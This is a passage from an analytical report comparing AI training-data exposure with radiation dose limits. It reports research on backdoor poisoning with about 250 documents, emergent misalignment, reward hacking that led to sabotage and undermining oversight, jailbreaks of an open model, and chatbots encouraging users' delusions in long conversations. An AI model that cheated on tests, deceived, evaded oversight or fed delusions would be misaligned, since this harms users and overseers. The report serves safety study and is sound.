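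Moonshot's result fits this explanation. If the security material had caused most of the rise, removing it should have undone most of it, but about five-sixths of the rise remained. However, the filter may have missed much of the security material, and Moonshot's scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Other open models provide some support. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai, another Chinese developer, advertised the "emergent" cyber capabilities of its GLM-5.3 and attributed every gain over GLM-5.2 to more post-training on the same base model. This would be better evidence if it were clear that the extra training contained no security tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in long attacks because it kept track of its progress, interpreted tool output correctly and recovered from failed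 approaches. An agent needs the same skills for any long programming job.

K3 also provides the best evidence on the other side, that hacking ability does not simply follow from general ability. It was close to the leading models in general ability, but the American standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute found that it was well behind them at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

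The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this weakness with an American accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If the accusation is true, K3 may have picked up Fable's skill at ordinary work without training on many attacks, since Anthropic restricts what Fable will do in cybersecurity. The training material would then matter more than it does in the general-skill explanation. K3 would also have been unusually weak at hacking for its general ability, and part of K3.1 Pro's gain would have been catching up.

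OpenAI's experience with biology is limited evidence of what filtering can do. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, with an emphasis on biology. To simulate an attacker, its researchers then fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking competitions. The results fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its "high" level of danger in both fields. But OpenAI gave no scores for an unfiltered gpt-oss, so nobody can tell how much of the shortfall in biology came from the filter. The browser also let the model look up facts that the filter had withheld.

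*Deep Ignorance* is still the clearest contrast with Kimi, since filtering left its models guessing at random on the hardest version of a biology test. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining, used models about four hundred times smaller than K3.1 Pro and asked factual questions. Any of these could explain part of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues' influenza result also suggests that biology isn't purely a matter of facts either. A fair test would filter one large model's training data for both subjects from the start, then give the model practical tasks in each.

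### After the weights came out

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published five days after the release, found that the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Using the same short piece of text each time raised this to as much as 99.4 per cent. The test measured the model's willingness to help, which the filter did not target. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can therefore use nearly all the hacking ability that the filter left in it.

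Fine-tuning could also restore what the filter removed. Antipov noted in October that nobody knew how hard this would be. K3.1 Pro's size gives it some protection that the small models in filtering experiments lacked. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. That rules out most individuals but not a company or a well-funded criminal group.

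Attackers could get training data more easily than in biology, because security researchers routinely publish flaws and explain how they work. An attacker could also train the model by trial and error on old versions of software. On Moonshot's test, however, fully restoring the lost ability would recover only two of the 21 tasks, so most attackers would have little reason to try.

### How far open models trail in cybersecurity

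A week before Moonshot's announcement, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. It used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate:

| Model | Weights | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
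| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April | 165 |

By October, the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171. The estimate is approximate because some scores are based on only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

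The gap in general ability is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December. These figures don't show that filtering caused the longer delay in cybersecurity, because Epoch based its estimate on GLM-5.3, whose developer promoted the model's hacking ability. Epoch and Raschka also used different tests and dates.

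### A lower score, and a more dangerous model

The case for Moonshot's filter is that it reduced a dangerous ability without obvious harm to the rest of the model. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2. Without a score for the unfiltered version, we can't tell how much the filter reduced programming ability, but it can't have ruined it. On the hacking test, the filter moved K3.1 Pro, an open model, from ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash to just behind it, though each margin was a single task if the test has 21.

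The case against is that Moonshot released a model that solves 2.4 times as many hacking tasks as its predecessor. Models at roughly this level can already be useful to attackers. Software developers often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

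How much harm follows is less certain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone still has to lure Firefox users to a malicious website. He had argued that even an open release of Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely held that view but admitted he was nervous about it.

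Both assessments of the filter can be correct because they use different baselines. K3.1 Pro is probably a little less dangerous than the model Moonshot would otherwise have released, but it is much more dangerous than what attackers could download from Moonshot in July. The first comparison is the right one for deciding whether to filter, and the second for deciding whether a filtered model is safe enough to release.

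Moonshot used a third baseline, the closed models already on the market. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that are better at cyberattacks than every existing model. It justified the release partly by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The company's aim is a capability limit, though narrower than the proposals to cap general ability. Moonshot filtered the training data to help meet this limit, but had to test the finished model to see whether it had.

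The limit also rises whenever a competitor releases a better closed model. Under a similar rule, a nuclear plant could raise its workers' radiation doses each year, as long as another plant had exceeded those doses three months earlier.

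## How small a dose matters: poisoned documents and bad examples

Moonshot removed some of the security material from Kimi's training. Whether a partial reduction is worth making depends on how harm changes with exposure. Under the linear model that the NRC uses for radiation, halving everyone's dose halves the expected harm. Experiments on language models have found several other relationships, most of which would be a poor basis for ALARA.

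### About 250 documents at every size

Radiation dose is measured in grays, or joules of energy per kilogram of tissue, so the same energy spread through a larger body is a smaller dose. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents online in the hope that a developer will train a model on them. Researchers similarly assumed that the attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption poisoning should get harder as models grow.

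Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly the same as models and their training sets grow. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text.

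The documents gave the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. A hundred documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and the models still wrote normally without the phrase. The team measured perplexity, which rises as text gets harder to predict. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and the trigger phrase caused a rise of more than 200.

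The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of all the training text, that is:

smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The share fell to less than a twentieth, and the backdoor worked just as well.

A limit set as a percentage would therefore fail to protect large models, because it allows more poisoned documents as the training set grows. If a rule capped poisoned text at 0.001 per cent of training tokens, the smallest model's data could include about 71 poisoned documents, fewer than the 100 that failed. The largest model's data could include about 1,550, six times as many as the backdoor needed.

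Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text. The backdoor probably also persists because its trigger phrase doesn't appear in ordinary text, so training on more clean text doesn't contradict what the model learned.

The pattern held in smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

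More complex behaviour may take more than 250 documents to implant. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers give a model before release.

Filtering can still make poisoning harder. If a filter catches 98 per cent of the poisoned documents, an attacker has to plant about 12,500 for 250 to get through. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught about that share, but nobody was trying to get past it. An attacker can make poisoned documents look ordinary, and the developer may not know what to search for.

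### Emergent misalignment

A backdoor stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger, but some training examples change how a model behaves in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported one such effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user.

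According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The dose, measured in lines of insecure code, was the same in both experiments, so the code alone can't explain the misbehaviour.

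Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their view, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character would give that advice, and this also strengthens the character's other habits.

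Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a fine-tuning set of 6,000. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the examples (1,500) were bad. With code, it took 75 per cent (4,500). Smaller shares could leave the misalignment score at zero. This looks like the pattern for radiation burns, which appear only above a threshold dose.

But the model had already begun to change below that threshold. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The pattern became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the model's answers still passed the test.

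### When the test misses the harm

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that models could pass the usual test and still misbehave elsewhere. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the usual questions in two ways. One was plain. The other told the model to write its answer in a format that programmers use, which resembled the bad training examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

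| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | Questions in a coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In the coding format, a model still misbehaved when only 5 per cent of its examples were insecure code, even though diluting the bad examples seemed to have solved the problem on plain questions. Wang and colleagues' internal warning sign had also changed at 5 per cent, so their apparent threshold may partly reflect the questions they asked.

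Misbehaviour in the coding format wasn't proportional to the dose either. GPT-4o's rate was 22.3 per cent at the lower share of insecure code and 25 per cent at the higher one, where a proportional increase would have taken it to about 100 per cent. On some individual questions, misbehaviour even fell as the researchers added more insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which all the fish recipes, 20 per cent of the total, contained poison and the rest were safe. The model always gave acceptable answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

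Most of this damage can be undone, unlike radiation damage. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1 per cent with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 ordinary conversations, and the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time when prompted in the coding format. A developer who asked only plain questions would probably have missed those answers.

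### Which examples do the damage

In radiation protection, a gray of alpha particles equals twenty times as many sieverts as a gray of gamma rays. Training examples would need weights too, because equal numbers of them can have very different effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared models trained on different selections from the same bad data, each 5 per cent of the total. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent and another only 20 per cent.

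Different models broadly agreed on which examples were harmful, but the most influential examples varied with the model's family and size. A developer therefore couldn't work out how heavily to weight each example on one model and reuse those weights for the next. Radiation protection would have the same problem if alpha particles were twenty times as harmful as gamma rays for one worker and five times for another.

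*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. A model that sees bad advice only about cars might learn to be wrong only about cars. When the bad advice covers several subjects, a generally bad character explains it more easily.

The form of the text also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text connected with the malicious characters inside several open models. They found stories of villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that they generated from the same content did. This suggests that training on a library of crime novels may do less damage than training on a few thousand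 bad replies in the assistant's own voice.

Examples that look harmless are the hardest for an exposure limit to handle. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used 90 questions with answers matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The researchers put these in a distinctive format and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a prompt used that format, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checked one document at a time would have found nothing to remove.

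Susceptibility also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, where the largest change was a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. But it cites an earlier study that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, after training on insecure code.

### Cheating learned in training

In these experiments somebody supplied the bad examples, but a model can also produce its own, and filtering the training text can't catch those. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, an automatic test usually determines whether the model succeeded. If the model finds a way to pass the test without doing the work, training rewards it for the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking.

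Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training. The researchers also gave the model AI-written documents about ways of cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave well outside programming, including by committing sabotage. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further training on human preferences left misbehaviour that appeared only in certain contexts, much as Dubiński's team had found in its own experiments.

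Learning to cheat doesn't always have such broad effects. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone sometimes found new tricks in unfamiliar tasks but did not become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored zero on their main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

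The documents in Anthropic's experiment may explain part of the difference, because they could have led a model to connect cheating with other things it had read about badly behaved AI. This is only a guess, since the experiments differed in other ways. Developers' practical way to reduce this kind of exposure is to repair the tests, though even that would not stop agents from picking up cheating from one another while they run.

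### Changing what the examples mean

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in place and changes the instructions before them. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began the training examples with a short instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, fine-tuned the model as usual, and then tested it without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to use capitals, though less reliably, and kept answering in English.

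The same method worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it showed almost no broad misalignment. Another of their training sets contained only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also caused some misalignment, which the same instruction reduced.

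Their explanation is that training changes a model most when it predicts the examples poorly. If an assistant gives bad code for no apparent reason, the model can predict the code better by becoming a worse assistant in general. If the instruction already calls for malicious behaviour, the bad code is easier to predict, so training changes the model less. A similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no protective effect.

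Inoculation reduces the harm without reducing the exposure, which a radiation shield cannot do. A limit on the number of bad examples would treat the inoculated model and the ordinary one as equally safe. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method on a model whose training rewarded answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts included an instruction to be brief, the model still learned almost all of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity.

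Protection of this kind can fail when a later instruction resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment, training models with an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" in role-play. Most of the models almost never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. Some did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

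Anthropic found that inoculation prompting greatly reduced the misalignment in its cheating study, and has used it to train its real models. Those models learn from their own attempts, which may make the protection more reliable. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers. When another model had written the answers, the original training instruction triggered misalignment in 21.6 per cent of replies. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and two variants of the instruction had no effect.

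### When exposure helps

Removing all the bad text can also make a model harder to control. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested filters for toxic text, meaning abuse and hate speech. Filtering out about 9 per cent of a large dataset made the model about 18 per cent less likely to write toxic text, by the study's combined score, and about 1 per cent worse at recognising it. On those figures, filtering seems worthwhile.

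Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, also measured the effect of later attempts to make a model less toxic. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on the same quantity of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. These posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the training data.

Before any intervention, the model trained with 10 per cent toxic text was more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 compared with 41.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues then used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept while it writes. Weak steering reduced the clean model's score to 36.3 and the other model's to 16.3, and both still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Training on human preferences after pretraining also worked better on the model trained with toxic text,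 reducing its score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model.

Li and colleagues explain that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the rest of the model. The best dose of toxic data in their experiments was about 10 per cent. Above that, toxicity after steering began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's level.

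Text about AI itself may have similar effects. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed in how much they read about AI systems behaving well or badly. They tested them on situations with one aligned and one misaligned choice, such as whether to avoid being shut down. For one set of questions, they had generated training documents about similar situations. For the other, they had not. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any further training:

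| Training text | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of the good examples also contained the hazard, because they described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. The filtered training data included almost nothing about such decisions, so the model may have had little to guide it.

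After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model with extra stories of bad behaviour unexpectedly made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suspect that, as in the toxicity experiment, a clear idea of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misalignment could persist.

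This evidence is limited. The models were small, the test was multiple choice, and the researchers trained each version only once. The added good stories also lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment. Still, like the DETER experiment, these results cast doubt on zero exposure as an aim for some material.

In radiation protection, hormesis is the claim that small doses are good for people. Its supporters argue that a little radiation stimulates the body's repair systems enough to outweigh the damage. The idea has little influence on regulation. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the proposal mentions hormesis by name only once. The INWORKS study of nuclear workers is evidence against hormesis, since it found a steeper rise in cancer deaths at low doses.

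The evidence that exposure helps models is better than the evidence that it helps people, because researchers can train nearly identical models on different doses, which nobody could ethically do with people. But it supports a narrower claim than hormesis, which would mean that the dose itself leaves a person healthier. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the toxic text alone made the model worse, and the benefit came only with steering or further training, so a developer who publishes the model without either gets only the harm.

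### Junk text and false text

Developers filter pretraining data for quality as well as danger, but large models may not need the quality filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared unfiltered samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with the output of five common filters. Small models did better with filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best with no filter if they trained for long enough.

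Mohri and colleagues then added junk to the data. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models, and web pages with their words shuffled even helped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn something from it. For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training without a filter would become better than filtering at about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

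Mohri and colleagues did not show that large models can safely be trained on anything. They mainly measured how well a model predicts text, and a model can do that very well and still have a backdoor. They also distinguish junk from falsehood. A large model can tell shuffled words from normal prose and learn from each separately, but it can't do the same with true and false statements that look exactly alike. They expect that enough pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France would teach a model the wrong capital.

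They argue that pages contradicting the correct answer are rare. In a sample of documents related to exam questions in astronomy, biology and genetics, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about well-known facts, because the true pages outweigh the false ones in training. But no ordinary page contradicts what a backdoor teaches the model, so the attacker's 250 documents don't have to outnumber anything.

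Mohri and colleagues suggest that a big enough model can handle bad data in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest. This ability protects the model from junk, but it may also help a backdoor, because a backdoor stored this way would leave the model's ordinary performance intact. Souly and colleagues' poisoned models did keep their ordinary performance.

### Four shapes of response

None of these experiments found the straight line that the NRC assumes for cancer. Their results fit four other shapes:

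| Shape | Clearest example | What happens as exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed count | Backdoors (Souly and colleagues) | The backdoor works until the number of documents drops below a level between 100 and 250, however large the training set |
| Threshold | Bad health advice (Wang and colleagues) | Misbehaviour disappears from the standard test below about 25%, but an internal warning sign remains |
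| Context-dependent | Insecure code (Dubiński and colleagues) | Plain questions show almost nothing, while questions that resemble the training examples still bring out misbehaviour at 5% |
| Beneficial up to a point | Toxic text (Li and colleagues) | The untreated model improves, but below about 10% it becomes harder to correct later |

A single limit on "hazardous text" would suit few of these cases. To prevent backdoors, it would have to limit the number of poisoned documents. A training set of 3.8 trillion tokens, the size of one heavily filtered public collection, holds more than 2 billion documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, and the developer would have to ensure that no more than about 100 were poisoned. For toxic text, a developer might want a target instead of a maximum.

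How harm changes with the dose also affects when a developer can reasonably stop reducing exposure. A nuclear plant can decide against a second layer of lead because it would prevent less harm than the first. For GPT-4o in the coding format, cutting the insecure code from 90 per cent of the examples to 20 per cent lowered misbehaviour by only about a tenth. Nearly all the benefit would have come from finding and removing the rest.

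## Limits on the length of conversations

A model is also exposed to hazardous material after training, and the simplest way to shorten that exposure is to end conversations sooner. Microsoft tried this in February 2023, within two weeks of adding an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In long sessions, the early Bing chatbot could produce remarks such as "I want to be human", according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, both because the model could lose track of which question it was answering and because it sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

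On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that the chatbot's context had to be cleared after each session "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft expected little inconvenience because most people found their answer within 5 turns.

Users complained, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 8 March it raised them again, to 10 and 120. Digital Trends (2023) quoted a Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, who attributed the increase to engineers' progress on quality. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported limits of 30 and 300 by 1 June. Sessions could then be twice as long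 as those in which Microsoft had first seen trouble. The limits gave engineers time to improve the chatbot, but because they kept changing it throughout, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the limits themselves helped.

### OpenAI's safeguards in long conversations

Two years later, people were having far longer conversations with chatbots. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of one man's exchanges with OpenAI's ChatGPT. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged his belief that the fate of the world depended on him.

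OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later.

OpenAI used reminders to take a break instead of a fixed limit. It also trained its models further and began moving sensitive conversations to safer models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Failures should therefore be rarer in ordinary use, but OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal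 planning or intent, so even rare failures could affect many people.

### How fast behaviour changes

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a user refuses to give up. They gave three open models a harmful request for either specialist medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the request, while a classifier judged every reply. These are the shares of safe replies:

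| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by only 19 more over the next 45 replies. Even Bing's five-turn limit would have come too late to prevent much of this decline.

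Salmani and Lewis do not blame length alone for the worsening replies, because the user's demands and the model's concessions also accumulate over the turns. The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as milder as the conversation went on, while the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that earlier messages still had an effect, although a mild follow-up question can serve the same harmful aim.

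A model's behaviour worsens more slowly when nobody is attacking it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models parts of real chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had the models write the next reply. When the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

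For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and the rate of behaviour such as declaring affection for the user by about 6 points. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on directly helping with harm. Most of the earlier replies in the conversations came from GPT-4o, an older model, and GPT-5.4 might never have let a conversation get that far. In the main test, with at most 20 messages of history, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6 per cent of replies, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

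A long history can also help a model detect that something is wrong. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional man who was gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the messages as signs of illness on day 3, Claude Opus 4.1 began on day 21, and four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant did so consistently from day 21, but never suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot. If every message had started a new session, the slower models might never have had enough evidence of his illness.

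*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies to a first message with their replies after 50 and 116 turns. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, and the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

### Drift away from the assistant character

A model learns many characters in pretraining, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant by default. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research partners, looked for signs of this character inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had each model play 275 other roles and compared its internal activity in those roles with its activity as the ordinary assistant. They used the difference to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character.

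They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in a model's position but only about 10 per cent of the change since the previous reply, so the model's earlier position mattered relatively little. A radiation dose, by contrast, only accumulates. In one conversation, a model that had been giving unethical advice returned to the assistant character after a few practical questions and then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

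Lu and colleagues also tried keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range. This reduced harmful replies to one kind of attack by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on general tests, and it did not limit the length of conversations. They did not test this method on frontier models.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did find drift in coding. They collected 57 real sessions with AI agents, mostly for programming, copied them at various points, and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A fresh model usually answers that it has no preferences, but many models named a favourite after a long session. In the main experiment, they tested 23 models on a session of 9,643 agent steps. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points lower after this session than after meaningless filler of the same length, on a scale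 of assistant-like behaviour from 0 to 3.

The two studies probably disagree about coding because Lu's team looked at internal activity during short coding chats, while Ding's team looked at answers to personal questions after much longer sessions. Naming a favourite language is harmless, so Ding's result shows that the models' character changed, but not that they became less safe.

Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measured point and then declined slightly, so a session limit would have to be very short to prevent it. Newer models vary widely. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a drop of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. The exact sizes are doubtful because the AI judges' scores conflicted even on whether the average model had drifted, though they agreed on which models drifted more.

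### What a new session clears

A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters. The model writes each reply by processing the text so far, including its own earlier replies, so one concession makes the next more likely. The developer's instructions are at the beginning and may influence the model less as the text after them grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models departed from such instructions within eight rounds. Even a single prompt can make a model depart from them if it contains enough examples of harmful answers.

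A new session contains none of the earlier text, so the model starts again as it was. By contrast, each dose a radiation worker receives stays on the worker's record and, under the linear model, permanently adds to the risk of cancer. Splitting a long conversation into four new ones could therefore reduce the total harm, whereas splitting a repair among four workers does not.

Attackers can use resets too, because each new session gives them another chance. Gemma's first reply to the medical request was safe 85 per cent of the time. Bing's original daily limit allowed ten full sessions. If ten first attempts on Gemma were independent of one another, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be:

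1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

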